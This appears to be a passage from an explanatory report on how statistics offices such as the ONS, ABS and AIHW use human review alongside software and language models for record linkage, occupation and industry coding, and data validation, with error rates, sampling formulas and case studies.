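Each pair was reviewed twice, and a third decision settled any conflict. Experts also rechecked about 15% of the matches and could overturn them. If each decision were wrong 5% of the time and the mistakes were independent, this best-of-three rule would cut the error rate to about 0.7%, and about one pair in ten would need a third decision. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same detail can mislead both reviewers. When they agree on a wrong answer, the pair doesn't get a third decision.

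The work is repetitive and tiring. Shipsey and Edwards report in an annex that researchers watched five matchers over video for a full day of a rehearsal in July 2020. Matchers got through about 18 people an hour on the shortlist task, while the fastest matcher got through 54 cases an hour on simpler pairs. Matchers took 10 to 30 minutes to get going in the morning and seemed more tired after lunch. Some misunderstood the household task but didn't feel confident enough to ask. The fastest matcher also referred fewer cases to experts than the others, and the researchers recommended checking that person's accuracy before drawing conclusions from the speed.

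### The errors that remained

Once the linkage was complete, staff checked a sample of the links:

| How the link was made | Links | Sample checked | False links in sample | Estimated false links in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 425,859 | 20,000 | 1 | 21 (0.005%) |
| By matchers | 22,527 | 2,000 | 13 | 146 (0.648%) |

Overall precision was 99.96%. The matchers made 5% of the links and about 87% of the estimated false links. They received the pairs that the software couldn't settle, so these figures don't show that people are worse at matching than software.

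Based on the rehearsals, the planners expected false-link rates of 0.2% when matchers worked on households, 0.4% on individual pairs and 10% on the shortlists. People made all of these decisions, but the expected error rate was 50 times higher for the shortlists than for households because the task was harder. The shortlists accounted for less than 3% of the expected clerical links but nearly half of the expected false ones. Comparing the accuracy of people and software would therefore require giving both the same pairs.

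To estimate missed links, matchers searched the whole census for 800 of the 12,221 survey respondents who were still unlinked. They found 12, which suggests about 184 missed links in total and a recall of 99.96%.

The ONS says that it could not have met both its precision and recall targets without clerical matching, and its figures support this. The automatic links alone would have given a recall of about 95%. Lowering the threshold would have found more true pairs, but in tests on 2011 census data, precision fell below its target before recall reached its own. In 2019 the ONS also worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to look for a fully automatic method, but they found nothing better for these data than combining rules with Fellegi-Sunter scores. That search predates language models that can judge such pairs, so its conclusion about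 what was possible in 2021 may no longer hold.

Clerical matching also made the errors less uneven across areas and ethnic groups. Clerical links were more likely than automatic ones to come from areas where it is hard to get people to respond to the census, and the ONS saw similar differences by ethnicity. Without the clerical links, the population estimates would have been worst in the areas whose census counts the survey was meant to correct.

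These error rates are limited by the fact that other clerical staff did the checking, and they could easily have accepted the same convincing false links as the original matchers. The ONS had a more independent test for missed links. Its Longitudinal Study follows about 1% of the population, selected by four undisclosed birthdays. Staff used NHS numbers to connect these people's census and survey records, which gave 5,528 matches. The original linkage had missed only three of them.

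That result is reassuring about recall, but the test didn't measure false links. It also included only people who had one of the four birthdays in both files, so it would normally have left out some of the hardest cases, those with a wrong birth date in one file.

### When there are too many pairs

The ONS also wanted to know how many people the census had counted twice at different addresses, such as students recorded both at university and at home. The UK Statistics Authority's *Census to census matching strategy 2021* describes a trial on data from the 2011 census. Comparing the census with itself took about 39 hours and produced 38.8 million candidate pairs. A score threshold cut these to 930,353, still far too many to review. Even at the pace of the fastest matcher in the 2020 rehearsal, looking at each pair once would take 50 people more than nine weeks.

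The office therefore wrote a program to copy its reviewers' reasoning. The program accepted a close match if other evidence confirmed it, for example if the whole family appeared at both addresses or one return listed the other address as a second home. Without such confirmation, it rejected pairs with common names, because two John Smiths born on the same day are probably different people, especially if their occupations differ.

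The definition of "common" came from the birthday problem. Among 23 people born in the same year, the chance that at least two share a birthday is slightly over 50%, and among 42 people it is about 90%. The program used 23 as its cutoff when other details of the two records differed, and 42 when they agreed.

An early version also accepted pairs with an uncommon name and no other confirmation. Staff checked 1,496 automatically accepted pairs and found 123 false links, all caused by this rule, even though two records with the same rare name and birthday would seem likely to belong to one person. The office removed the rule, and the next check found no false links. Checking this small sample corrected a rule that the software was applying to hundreds of thousands of pairs, whereas reviewing individual pairs usually corrects only those pairs.

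The revised program still left 213,770 pairs for people to review. The ONS gave up on classifying everyone and planned to estimate the number of duplicates by sampling. For each type of person in each region, it would start with a random sample of 5,000 people. If that sample contained fewer than 102 duplicates, the ONS would usually draw more samples, with sizes based on the number of duplicates found so far, until it had found 102, enough to bring the relative standard error just under 10%. This method gives a good estimate of double counting without identifying most of the people who were counted twice.

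### What reviewers need to see

Few experiments have tested reviewers on pairs with known answers. Boyd, Guiver and colleagues (2016) did so with artificial records in *A Simple Sampling Method for Estimating the Accuracy of Large Scale Record Linkage Projects*. Two of them worked at the AIHW, so the institute has had staff who knew how to measure clerical review, despite the omissions in its transparency statement.

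They generated 495,369 records for 47,337 invented people, added realistic errors, and linked the records with a Fellegi-Sunter model. They then sorted the pairs into 31 batches by match weight and sampled 100 from each. Seven people with different amounts of linkage experience reviewed the sample.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

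Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.601. If reviewers accept about half the pairs, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.6 means that two reviewers agree on about 80%. Boyd and colleagues call this good, which is reasonable by the usual conventions, but the decision on many pairs still depended on who reviewed them.

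The seven reviewers' estimates of overall precision and recall were much more consistent than that, but at low match weights the reviewers shared a bias towards rejecting pairs that belonged to the same person. A best-of-three rule can do little about such shared errors. They made precision look slightly worse than it was and recall slightly better, because a true match that no reviewer recognises isn't counted as missed.

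The reviewers said that true matches were hard to recognise because few fields were available and errors had accumulated. But they could also see each pair's match weight, and a low weight may have encouraged them to reject the pair, which would be a form of automation bias. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody reviewed the pairs with the weights hidden.

Boyd and colleagues also tested an automated reviewer, a set of rules that one of the seven human reviewers had developed while reviewing real records. Its estimates of precision and recall were about as good as those of the human reviewers. Both judged the same pairs, which allows a direct comparison that the census figures couldn't provide. However, the human reviewers had no household information or scanned forms to look at, so the conditions didn't favour them.

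Giving reviewers better information seems to matter more than selecting better pairs. In *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026) took difficult pairs from a large public population database and made samples of 100 true matches and 100 false ones. They varied the range of agreement patterns in each sample and which identifying details the reviewer could see. The six researchers reviewed all the samples themselves, without knowing which pairs were true matches. The choice of details affected their decisions more than the variety of patterns did.

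They also concluded that reviewers compare each pair with a mental picture of what a match looks like, which would explain how experienced people can disagree over the same evidence. One reviewer may expect a woman's surname to change, while another treats a different surname as strong evidence against a match. But this conclusion comes from six linkage specialists judging their own test, a small and unusual group, and clerks might behave differently.

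Screen layout can also help reviewers. Many work in spreadsheets, where comparing two long rows is tiring. O'Dair, Edwards and Scott (2022), in *The Clerical Resolution Online Widget (CROW)*, describe a free program from the ONS that shows one pair at a time and can highlight the differences. They estimate that it saved 25% of the time on one survey linkage, and users reported less eye strain. They also say highlighting makes decisions more accurate, but they give no error rates to support this. Highlighting caused problems in the 2020 rehearsal of the separate census system, where it marked whole addresses as different because only one file used commas, and it sometimes hid middle names.

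### Choosing which pairs to review

Reviewing only the uncertain pairs misses the errors the software made with confidence, and there can be many. *Multifile Partitioning for Record Linkage and Duplicate Detection* (2021) describes a model that linked homicide records across three files and could leave records undecided for clerical review. The model left 11% of records undecided, but this raised precision only from 90% to 93%, so about 7% of the links it made were still false.

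Agencies that want to know their error rates therefore sample from the confident decisions as well. They usually divide the pairs into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, calculate the number of pairs to review in a stratum like this:

n = z²p(1 − p)N ÷ [z²p(1 − p) + w²(N − 1)]

- **N** is the number of pairs in the stratum.
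- **p** is the expected share of true matches.
- **w** is the margin of error that the agency will accept.
- **z** is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

To estimate the share of true matches among 1,000 pairs within five percentage points, an agency that expects a share of 50% needs to review 278 pairs. For a million pairs it needs about 384, because the precision of a sample depends mostly on its own size. If the agency expects 95% of the 1,000 pairs to be true matches, 69 are enough. But in a stratum of ten pairs with an expected share of 50%, it needs to review all ten, so the total number of reviews grows quickly in a design with many small strata.

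An agency with a fixed number of staff hours can spend more of them on pairs where errors are more likely. When planning checks on automatic census links, Shipsey and Edwards expected one false link in 100,000 among some 205,000 higher-scoring pairs, and one in 1,000 among some 17,000 lower-scoring pairs. They proposed to review about 5% of the first group and 54% of the second. They planned no review of another 306,000 pairs, which both a fixed rule and a very high score supported. They had already examined 500 pairs from that group that were absent from the 2011 linkage, and found no false links.

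An older linkage of Australian census records by the ABS shows the risk of reviewing too few of the easy cases. The ABS made 800,759 links in several rounds, and staff reviewed 2,583 pairs. They estimated that 5.3% of the links were false, with rates of up to 21.4% in the looser rounds. The strictest round made 544,925 of the links, about two-thirds, but staff reviewed only 30 pairs from it. They found no errors, so the 5.3% estimate counts every link from that round as correct. Finding no errors in 30 pairs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, which could mean 50,000 more false links. The real number was probably much lower, since those records agreed on all the key fields, and the ABS allowed for some uncertainty by giving a range of 5% to 10%. Even so, reviewing a few hundred more pairs from that round would have been worthwhile.

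### A bias in the sampling experiment

Lam and colleagues tested their design on 50,000 records with known answers, which gave about 478,000 candidate pairs. They divided the pairs into ten bands by score, then by which fields agreed, by gender, and by how many plausible matches each record had. They did this because an overall error rate can hide problems near a threshold or within one group of people.

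In the fuller version of the design, people reviewed 22.9% of all pairs. Over five repetitions, its estimate of the overall match rate (the share of candidate pairs that are true matches) was wrong by 4.24 percentage points on average. In a reduced version, people reviewed 7.2% of pairs, and the estimate was wrong by 9.32 points.

Both designs must have a bias, meaning an error in the same direction each time, so the difference between them is not simply due to reviewing fewer pairs. Errors due to chance would have varied from one sample to the next, but the worst repetitions were wrong by 4.28 and 9.36 points, hardly more than the average. Chance errors would also have been much smaller, because the design with fewer pairs still reviewed 34,263, and a simple random sample of that size would be within about half a point of the truth 19 times in 20.

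The results for individual bands show that the cheaper design tended to overestimate the share of true matches. In the lowest band, only 0.17% of pairs were true matches, but the design's estimates were off by an average of 3.53 points. Estimates can't go below zero, so they must have been too high on average. The same reasoning applies to the next three bands. The errors in all ten bands add up to the overall 9.32 points only if the estimates were too high in nearly all of them.

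Reviewers' mistakes can't have pushed all the estimates upwards, because the simulation used the correct answers in place of human decisions. The linkage model's scores were poor. In one band, it gave pairs an average match probability of 2%, but 71% of them were true matches. However, the design uses the scores only to form groups and set sample sizes, so poor scores should make the estimates less precise without pushing them all upwards.

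A weighting problem could explain the results. For example, a band might have 900 pairs that share a common pattern of agreement, 1% of them true matches, and 100 pairs with rare patterns, 40% of them true matches. The real match rate is 4.9%. If staff review 50 pairs of each kind, an unweighted average would give 20.5%, because pairs with rare patterns make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the band. A smaller budget would make this worse, because the formula reduces the samples from large strata but still requires at least one pair from each tiny one, so rare patterns take up a growing share of the sample.

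This is only a guess. Lam and colleagues' published formula weights each stratum by its size, so a weighting error would have to be in how they ran the simulation. They don't discuss the bias, and they call the fuller design's estimates accurate. Their code is public, so someone could check. Until someone does, an agency shouldn't use 4.24 and 9.32 to decide how many reviewers to hire.

Lam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the errors real reviewers would make. Suppose 2% of an agency's links are false, and its reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the true links and catch 80% of the false ones. They will report a false-link rate of about 3.6%. Reviewing ten times as many pairs would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the overestimate.

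### Estimating errors without reviewers

Some statisticians try to measure linkage error without asking people to judge pairs. *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages* (2019) proposes simulating the linkage many times and counting how often it recovers the right pairs. The motivation is partly cost, but the paper also points out that nobody can be certain of a link even after clerical review.

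*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) describes a Statistics Canada method that models linkage error using the number of links each record receives. The paper starts with a survey linked to a complete census, so every survey record has exactly one true match. A record with no links must therefore have a missed link, and a record with three links must have at least two false ones. A record with one link is ambiguous, because the link could be to the true match or to another person's record.

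A statistical model deals with the ambiguity by assuming that the software finds the true partner with some probability and makes false links at random at some average rate. Say the software finds 95% of true partners and makes an average of 0.05 false links per record. Of 1,000 survey records, about 48 will have no link, 906 will have one, and 46 will have two or more. The total is about 1,000 links for 1,000 people, the same as if every link were correct, but precision and recall are both only 95%. The model estimates both percentages from the three counts. It can also allow for common names, which get more false links than rare ones.

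The method doesn't need the independence assumption that caused problems with twins in the Fellegi-Sunter model, but it does require that the decision to link two records not depend on any other record. This excludes systems like NHS England's Master Person Service, which compares the candidates with one another before choosing. Censuses also miss people, so a survey record without a link may have no matching census record. The method handles this either by linking so loosely that almost no true pairs are missed, or by modelling several linkage rules together.

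They tested the method on simulated populations of 100,000, in which each file covered 90% of the people. When the software found 99.6% of the true pairs, the version with several rules typically estimated the coverage to within about 0.2 percentage points. Two older methods, which relied on clerical review of 1,000 pairs, were typically wrong by about 2 percentage points, even though the simulated reviewers made no mistakes. A larger review would have narrowed that gap.

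The simulated people also had surnames and birth dates that were independent of one another's. The method assumes this kind of independence, but real people have relatives who share their surname and often their address. An agency would need to test the method on real families before replacing its reviewers, and even then it would learn only how many links were false, without knowing which ones to correct.

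## Turning written answers into standard codes

A person who writes "teacher" on a survey form could belong in any of eight categories in the UK's official list of occupations, from nursery teaching to university teaching. Classification coding means choosing one of the list's 412 categories for each answer. Statistics offices do the same for industries, household purchases and causes of death. As with record pairs, software scores the candidates and accepts the best one if its score passes a threshold. Human coders classify the remaining answers.

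The codes are hierarchical. In the code for primary school teaching, 2314, the leading 2 stands for professional occupations. If software codes a primary school teacher as 2313, secondary teaching, the error affects the detailed table but not the table of broad groups.

Causes of death need an extra step. A doctor might certify that a woman died of pneumonia, which followed a broken hip, which followed a fall. Each condition gets a code, and international rules then determine which one is the underlying cause for the main tables, in this case the fall. The US National Center for Health Statistics began building software for this work in the 1960s, and specialist coders handle the certificates it can't resolve. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted automatic coding much later, using software trained on injury reports that staff had already coded. The software assigned about 5% of the codes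 in the bureau's 2014 survey of workplace injuries and more than 80% by 2019.

### What the threshold buys

For the 2021 census of England and Wales, the ONS used software that mostly compared spellings. It first looked for an exact match in an index of known answers. If there was none, it counted the single-letter edits needed to turn the written answer into an indexed one and converted the count into a score from 0 to 1. For questions such as country of birth, staff set the threshold at 0.8 after testing how many answers it coded and how well.

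On the usual version of this score, "Irland" gets 0.86 against "Ireland" and passes. "Slovekia" gets 0.88 against both "Slovakia" and "Slovenia", because it is one letter away from each. A high score therefore doesn't always mean there is only one good candidate.

Jobs and industries needed more elaborate matching, with different thresholds for different indexes. On a scale from 0 to 10, the software accepted a word match of 8 against the main occupation index but required 10 against a list of phrases and misspellings from earlier surveys. The ONS published these results for the census as a whole:

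| Question | Coded automatically | Quality target | Quality achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | 99.4% | 98% | about 100% |
| Main language | 98.2% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Religion | 93.4% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Sexual orientation | 82.6% | none given | 90.5% |
| Occupation | 65.3% | 89% | 97.1% |
| Industry | 52.7% | 88% | 97.0% |

The last column comes from a 1% sample that staff checked after both the software and the human coders had finished, so it measures their combined accuracy, not the software's alone. For occupation, 2.9% of codes were wrong, but the table doesn't show how many of those errors came from the software. If the coders made no mistakes, the software was wrong about 4.4% of the time. If the software made none, the coders were wrong about 8.4% of the time.

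It also gives only one setting for each question. An invented example shows the effect of moving the threshold. Suppose that, out of 1,000 job descriptions, the software would get 2% of the 650 highest-scoring ones wrong, 10% of the next 150, and 40% of the last 200. Human coders would get 8% of the descriptions in the two lower groups wrong, because those descriptions are hard.

| The software codes | Its errors | People code | Their errors | Total errors |
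|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 13 | 350 | 28 | 41 |
| 800 | 28 | 200 | 16 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 108 | 0 | 0 | 108 |

Lowering the threshold to include the middle group saves 150 reviews and adds three errors, which is probably a good tradeoff, but lowering it again would be a very bad one. To find the right setting, an office needs to know how often its coders are wrong at each level of difficulty, which the census table doesn't show.

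The census coders also did work that was arguably more useful than coding the answers the software couldn't match. While the census was still running, specialists reviewed the phrases that most often failed to match and added suitable ones to the indexes, about 2,400 for industry and 850 for occupation. The software then coded every later use of those phrases, so each decision, right or wrong, could affect many answers.

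### ClassifAI

Comparing spellings doesn't help much when an answer and the official description share no words. For example, "I fix fridges for supermarkets" belongs with the repair of refrigeration equipment, but counting the edits needed to turn one phrase into the other won't match them. One remedy is to train a classifier on answers that people have already coded. According to slides published by the US National Academies, such a classifier needs a lot of good labelled data and can perform poorly on new kinds of job. But it can't produce a code that isn't on the official list.

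ClassifAI, the ONS's newer tool, needs no such training. The prototype described in *ClassifAI* (ONS Data Science Campus) worked in two steps. First, as in EnsembleLink, an embedding model compared the survey answer with every official industry description by meaning and produced a shortlist of codes. A larger model, Google's Gemini-Pro, then received the answer and the shortlist and either picked the best code or returned "uncodable" with a question that would settle which code applied. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation. As with the shortlists in the census linkage, if the first step leaves out the right code, the second step cannot recover it.

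The ONS team tested the ClassifAI prototype on thousands of labour market survey answers from October 2023 to March 2024, treating the codes assigned by clerical coders as correct. ClassifAI agreed with the coders slightly more often than logistic regression, a much simpler trained model. However, that result covers only answers that a person had been able to code, and vague answers are a large part of the problem.

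In April 2025 the ONS began using the tool in production to code occupations in the Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings, and later used it to code industries in a survey of business employment. The ONS calls the April launch its first direct use of generative AI in a statistical process. Such use is still unusual. In *Innovation and regulatory evolution*, the Office for Statistics Regulation found that AI in UK official statistics was used mostly for research, testing and administrative support.

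The figures for how well ClassifAI works come from the office's own staff. Benford (2026) writes in *Firmer footing* that the tool halved the processing time for occupation coding. The Financial Times published more exact figures in August 2026 in an interview-based story, which the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita summarised in *AI zamiast ręcznej pracy*. Andrew Banks, a senior data specialist at the ONS, put the saving at 350 hours a year across two surveys and said that accuracy in coding industries had risen from 71% to 80%.

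That would cut errors by almost a third, from 29 to 20 in every 100. The time saved is modest, about ten weeks of one person's work. But an accuracy figure means little unless readers know who set the right answers and how detailed the codes were, and the newspaper account gives neither. In its updates, the ONS claims better accuracy but gives no percentage, and it doesn't specify which codes people still check.

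The gap between ClassifAI's 80% and the census's 97% does not show that ClassifAI is worse than the census coding, because the census figure includes the work of human coders and the surveys differ. The kind of check also matters, since someone who is asked whether a given code is acceptable will probably agree more often than someone who codes the same answer from scratch and compares.

### Survey Assist

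Over half of respondents to the Transformed Labour Force Survey, the ONS's new online survey about work, give too little detail about their job or industry, and nobody can go back to ask them once the survey closes. A human coder who receives the answer "school", for example, can't find out whether it was a primary or a secondary school.

The ONS's *Survey Assist*, an October 2025 public record of the tool of the same name, describes a prototype meant to get missing detail while the person is still answering the survey. It covers industry codes, with occupations to follow. If the answer directly matches an official entry, as "primary school" does, the software suggests that code. Otherwise, ClassifAI proposes candidate codes, and a language model writes follow-up questions to tell them apart, one open and one with fixed options. The software then chooses a code using all the answers.

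In early tests, the extra question cut the number of unclassifiable answers by more than half, according to the ONS. In a later trial with 1,000 people, Rzeczpospolita reports, it allowed a more precise code for 43% of them, and no fewer people finished the survey. A more precise code isn't necessarily more correct, since software can always produce five digits. But the question collects information that no later reviewer could supply, so it probably does improve accuracy.

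People check the codes during testing only. Once the tool is running, the ONS plans to let its decisions stand, because the volume is too large for clerical review. Three other checks remain:

- The software will regularly recode a fixed set of answers that people have already coded, to show whether its performance has changed.
- Staff will look into industries or occupations that seem to have too many or too few people before publication.
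- Analysts will judge whether the final statistics are plausible.

The fixed set of answers is good at detecting changes in the underlying model, which Google can update. It is less good at detecting changes in the world, because its answers stay the same while the economy changes. Another problem, specific to this tool, is that the old respondents never saw the new follow-up questions. In development, the ONS therefore planned to have simulated people answer them, but real people may give vaguer answers or misunderstand the questions.

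Respondents don't see the code assigned to their answer and can't correct it. The ONS argues that they don't need to, because the codes are used only for statistics about groups. That is a fair point about harm, but leaving respondents out loses a valuable check on accuracy, since the respondent is the one person who knows the right answer. Although showing everyone a plain description of their assigned industry would lengthen the survey, showing it to a few hundred respondents chosen at random would let the ONS measure error without relying on its own coders.

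Survey Assist doesn't itself remove human coders, because the new survey already codes answers automatically. The older Labour Force Survey uses some clerical coding. Benford expects the new survey to supply the UK's headline labour market figures from 2027, and that switch will end the coders' part in producing them.

### Who decides which code is right

An accuracy figure for coding measures how often the codes match those assigned by a particular person or group. *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey Using Artificial Intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) is unusually clear about whose codes it used for comparison. In Zambia, interviewers assign occupation and industry codes in the field, using codebooks of 433 and 306 pages. The researchers had officials at the national statistics agency recode 1,000 survey records independently of the interviewers, and treated the officials'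 codes as correct.

The software retrieved the 20 codes closest in meaning to each answer. If none of these was a suitable "not elsewhere classified" code, it added one, because those descriptions are too vague for a search by meaning to find. A language model, given 11 worked examples of common mistakes, then chose one code from the list.

| | Interviewers | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation, all four digits correct | 50.7% | 62.5% |
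| Industry, all four digits correct | 47.7% | 65.5% |

All the models were more accurate than the interviewers, and one of the cheapest cost about a dollar per 1,000 records. By the officials' standard, roughly half of the detailed codes the interviewers had assigned were wrong. Human coding is evidently not very reliable when interviewers have to do it in a doorway with a 433-page book.

But the comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers, who heard the whole conversation, whereas the model worked from the short notes they typed. For example, a man might say that he grows some maize but mostly fishes, and the interviewer might type "subsistence farmer" and pick the code for fishing. Officials coding from that note would mark the interviewer wrong and the model right. Rossow and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they attribute most of the models' remaining errors to incomplete descriptions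 or mistakes in the officials' codes. They think the models had reached the best score possible on this dataset. If so, the limit comes from the notes and the labels, and better notes would raise it.

Purchases are harder to study because a single household can report hundreds of them. Machine learning saved Norway's statistics office a great deal of labour in its 2022 household budget survey, but people still had to code a significant share of purchases by hand. In the office's early experiments, a free version of ChatGPT was about as accurate as a human coder, while smaller language models running on the office's own computers were less accurate. In Britain, the ONS has built a tool that extracts and codes the items on photographed receipts, cutting the work per household from about three hours to a few minutes. It planned to start using the tool in April 2026, but by July the ONS (2026)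 had postponed this to the end of the financial year.

Sometimes the official list is too coarse, so there are no existing codes to check a model's answers against. Canadian researchers used a language model to sort 57,135 census job descriptions into finer groups of child-care workers. Subject experts helped to develop the categories, according to *AI could improve how Canada tracks its early learning and child care* in the International Journal of Population Data Science, so what counts as a right answer depends partly on their judgement.

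### Sending coders a set of codes

A threshold on a single score gives coders little help with uncertain answers. Conformal prediction instead produces a set of codes for each answer, designed to include the correct code at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. Statisticians have begun to apply it to industry coding.

Suppose the software scores its three best codes at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.09. The first two add up to 0.9, which is below 0.95. Adding the third brings the total to 0.99, so the 95% set contains all three. A coder can then choose among three codes instead of several hundred.

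This simple sum works only if the scores are honest probabilities, and they often aren't. Conformal prediction corrects for that with a calibration sample. Take 999 answers that people have already coded:

1. For each answer, add up the software's scores from the highest downwards until you reach the code that the human chose, and write down the total.
2. Sort the 999 totals from smallest to largest.
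3. Use the 950th as the cutoff in place of 0.95.

If new answers resemble the calibration answers, a new answer's total is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions among the others. It therefore has a 95% chance of being at or below the 950th, and if it is, the set contains the right code. If the software is overconfident, the cutoff might be 0.995, and the set in the example would need a fourth code.

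The method is attractive because this holds however bad the scores are. Bad scores make the sets longer, which takes more of the coders' time but doesn't add hidden errors. However, the method has limits that matter when deciding what people review.

The 95% coverage is an average over all answers. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers get a set with only one code, and the office accepts those automatically. The method allows about 50 of the 1,000 sets to miss the correct code, and all 50 could be among the 700, which would mean an error rate of about 7% in the answers nobody reviews. Coverage could likewise be above 95% for common jobs and far below it for rare ones, unless the office calibrates them separately.

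Retrieval also sets a limit, because if the shortlist contains the right code for only 93% of answers, no cutoff can reach 95% from the shortlist alone. The "right" code is the one the calibration coders chose, so the results reflect their habits. If the official list changes or the survey starts asking different questions, the 95% guarantee no longer holds until someone codes a new sample.

### When another agency uses the codes

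The ABS has turned its occupation coder into a service for others. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service* describes a model that the ABS trained on de-identified job descriptions. The model is a hierarchical support vector machine, a classifier that learns boundaries between categories and follows the levels of the official list. It codes a "brickie" as a bricklayer, and staff can see which words led to a code.

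By September 2025, six government agencies and eight other organisations were using the service. Queensland's statistics office coded 100,000 records in five minutes, a job that had taken its staff weeks. The ABS also intended to use it for the August 2026 census.

Other agencies can connect the service to their own systems, and the listed uses include coding in real time inside administrative forms. There, the code goes into a record about a named person, so a mistake could affect that person directly. The commission lists "service delivery" as one of the purposes of coding job descriptions. As a hypothetical example, if a training department paid subsidies for certain trades, the wrong code could cost an applicant money. Western Australia's training department has said of the service that "we are thinking of more and more uses for it".

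The ABS can send doubtful census answers to its own coders, but it isn't there to check the work of a clerk in another department. The commission's account doesn't cover who checks codes there, or whether anyone does. The receiving agency has to decide that. The ABS's public assurance that its AI won't affect individuals doesn't settle the question, because the effect would come from someone else's decision.

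A form has one advantage over a census file because the applicant is present to check the code. An agency could display "bricklayer" and ask whether it is correct. This would be a better check than most clerical review, at almost no cost, but only if the form shows the code and lets people change it.

### The 2022 miscoding

In July 2022 the ONS announced that several of its surveys had been assigning people to the wrong occupations since January 2021, when it moved from its 2010 list of occupations to the 2020 one. Machine learning was not involved. Interviewers in the Labour Force Survey chose codes with the help of an index, and the error lasted 18 months even with a person involved in the coding.

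The fault was in how the system handled extra details in the index, and it could assign the wrong code when the choice depended on one of them. For example, the category for a financial accountant at a coal mine depends on whether the person is qualified. The ONS estimated that 209 of the 412 detailed occupations were at high risk, meaning that the fault could have affected more than half of the cases in each. It thought that even in those occupations, most people had probably received the right code.

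The errors had little net effect on the nine broad groups, with estimates ranging from −0.2% for associate professionals to +0.3% for professionals. Workers in the high-risk occupations were also similar to all workers in age, sex, ethnicity and region. A reviewer who checked whether the headline tables seemed plausible would have seen no sign of the errors.

The timing probably also helped to hide it. Detailed figures were bound to jump in January 2021 because the categories had changed, so anyone who noticed an odd movement could attribute it to the new categories.

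The ONS began recoding the data from January 2021 to September 2022, partly by software and partly by hand. Its paper *The revision of miscoded occupational data* announced the changes to the Labour Force Survey. To estimate the extent of the miscoding, ONS analysts had compared the codes of people who were interviewed both just before and just after the switch to the new list and were still in the same job. If a person's broad occupational group had changed and the new list didn't explain the change, miscoding was the likely cause. The data for that comparison existed by the spring of 2021.

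## Finding errors in datasets before they are used

By the time the ONS announced its occupation error, it had 18 months of data to recode. The point of data validation is to find such problems before anyone uses a dataset. This is hard for a national health agency because it works from copies. The AIHW notes in a data quality statement that it has no direct access to hospital records, so it can't look up whether a patient really stayed nine days. Instead, it checks three things when data arrive:

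- **Valid values.** A code for sex must be on the official list.
- **Logical consistency.** Nobody can enter hospital after dying.
- **Historical consistency.** A hospital's total should not be ten times last year's without a reason.

### Fixed rules

Suppliers run many of these checks themselves. The AIHW's *About Validata™* describes a web tool that checks an uploaded file against fixed rules and returns a list of errors, usually within seconds. The supplier can correct the file and try again until it passes. Homelessness services have sent their data to the AIHW this way since September 2018. Logicly's *Online Validator Documentation* describes a similar tool, in which the supplier classifies each reported error and can discuss the file with AIHW staff before submitting it.

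The first human reviewer works for the data supplier. This is sensible because only the supplier can check the original record, but the supplier also wants the file to pass. A clerk who replaces an impossible birth date with 1 January 1900 may satisfy the validation rule but cause problems later when records are linked.

The AIHW mentions only fixed rules when it describes Validata, but its AI transparency statement lists dataset validation among its uses of machine learning. An outsider therefore can't tell which collections a model checks.

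The Victorian Department of Health's *Victorian Admitted Episodes Dataset (VAED) manual 2026-27 Section 8 Validation* (2026) contains a long list of rules for checking hospital data in the state of Victoria, including checks for invalid birth dates, invalid Medicare numbers and admissions that overlap an existing one. It grades the results as rejections, fatal errors or warnings. Some grading is necessary because some suspicious values, such as an age of 108, may be correct, while others, such as a birth date in the future, are impossible.

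Rules only catch errors that somebody thought of in advance. They also work poorly for values that are possible but unlikely. A rule that flags any count more than 50% above last year's will catch a hospital that typed an extra zero, but it will also flag every small clinic that went from two patients to four.

### Models that predict a value

A model can predict each value from everything else in the record, replacing the crude comparison with last year's value. Software then flags records where the reported value is far from the prediction.

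The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Plausi++* (2024) reports a trial of error detection on about 106,000 staff records from 13 universities. The office trained a gradient-boosted tree model, the same kind the ONS used to find census candidates. It predicted whether each record belonged to a professor, another lecturer, a researcher, an assistant or doctoral student, or an administrator. The prediction differed from the reported category in 8,262 records, or 8%.

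The office also wanted to give reviewers a reason for each flag. Software changed the other fields one at a time to see whether a different value would make the prediction match the university's entry. It found such a field for 4,055 of the flags. Staff set aside the cases where that field was age, because the office already verified ages separately.

Staff then selected the most suspicious records from four common kinds of mismatch and sent them to the universities, which confirmed that every record was correct. One researcher had taught more than usual because a professorship was vacant. Some people had finished a doctorate and started a research job in the same year. Two universities focused on teaching, and the model put almost half of their researchers in another category.

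The office concluded that its data were very good and did not add the model to its routine checks. The data may be that good, but the universities were checking their own submissions. The office also acknowledges that a model trained on past data can learn the mistakes in them and then fail to flag them.

The model's 94% accuracy did not measure how well it found errors. If one record in 1,000 was wrong, there were 106 errors in total. Even if the model had flagged all of them, reviewers would have had to open about 78 records to find each error, and the other 77 would have been correct records of people with unusual jobs.

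### Anomaly detectors

A predictor like the Swiss one needs a target field, such as job category. An anomaly detector instead looks for records unlike the rest, so nobody has to choose a field to predict or label past errors.

An isolation forest finds unusual records by splitting the data at random. It picks a field, picks a random value between the lowest and highest, splits the records there, and repeats until each record is alone. Suppose nine clinics report between 10 and 50 stays and a tenth reports 9,000. The first split will separate the tenth from all the others 99.6% of the time, whereas a clinic reporting 30 will usually take several splits. The software repeats the whole process hundreds of times, building a "tree" of splits each time, and flags the records that take the fewest splits on average to isolate.

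The method flags isolated values even when they are correct, so it might flag the country's only large burns unit every year. It is much worse at finding an error that many suppliers share. If a software update makes 200 hospitals record the wrong discharge date in the same way, their records resemble one another and no longer look isolated.

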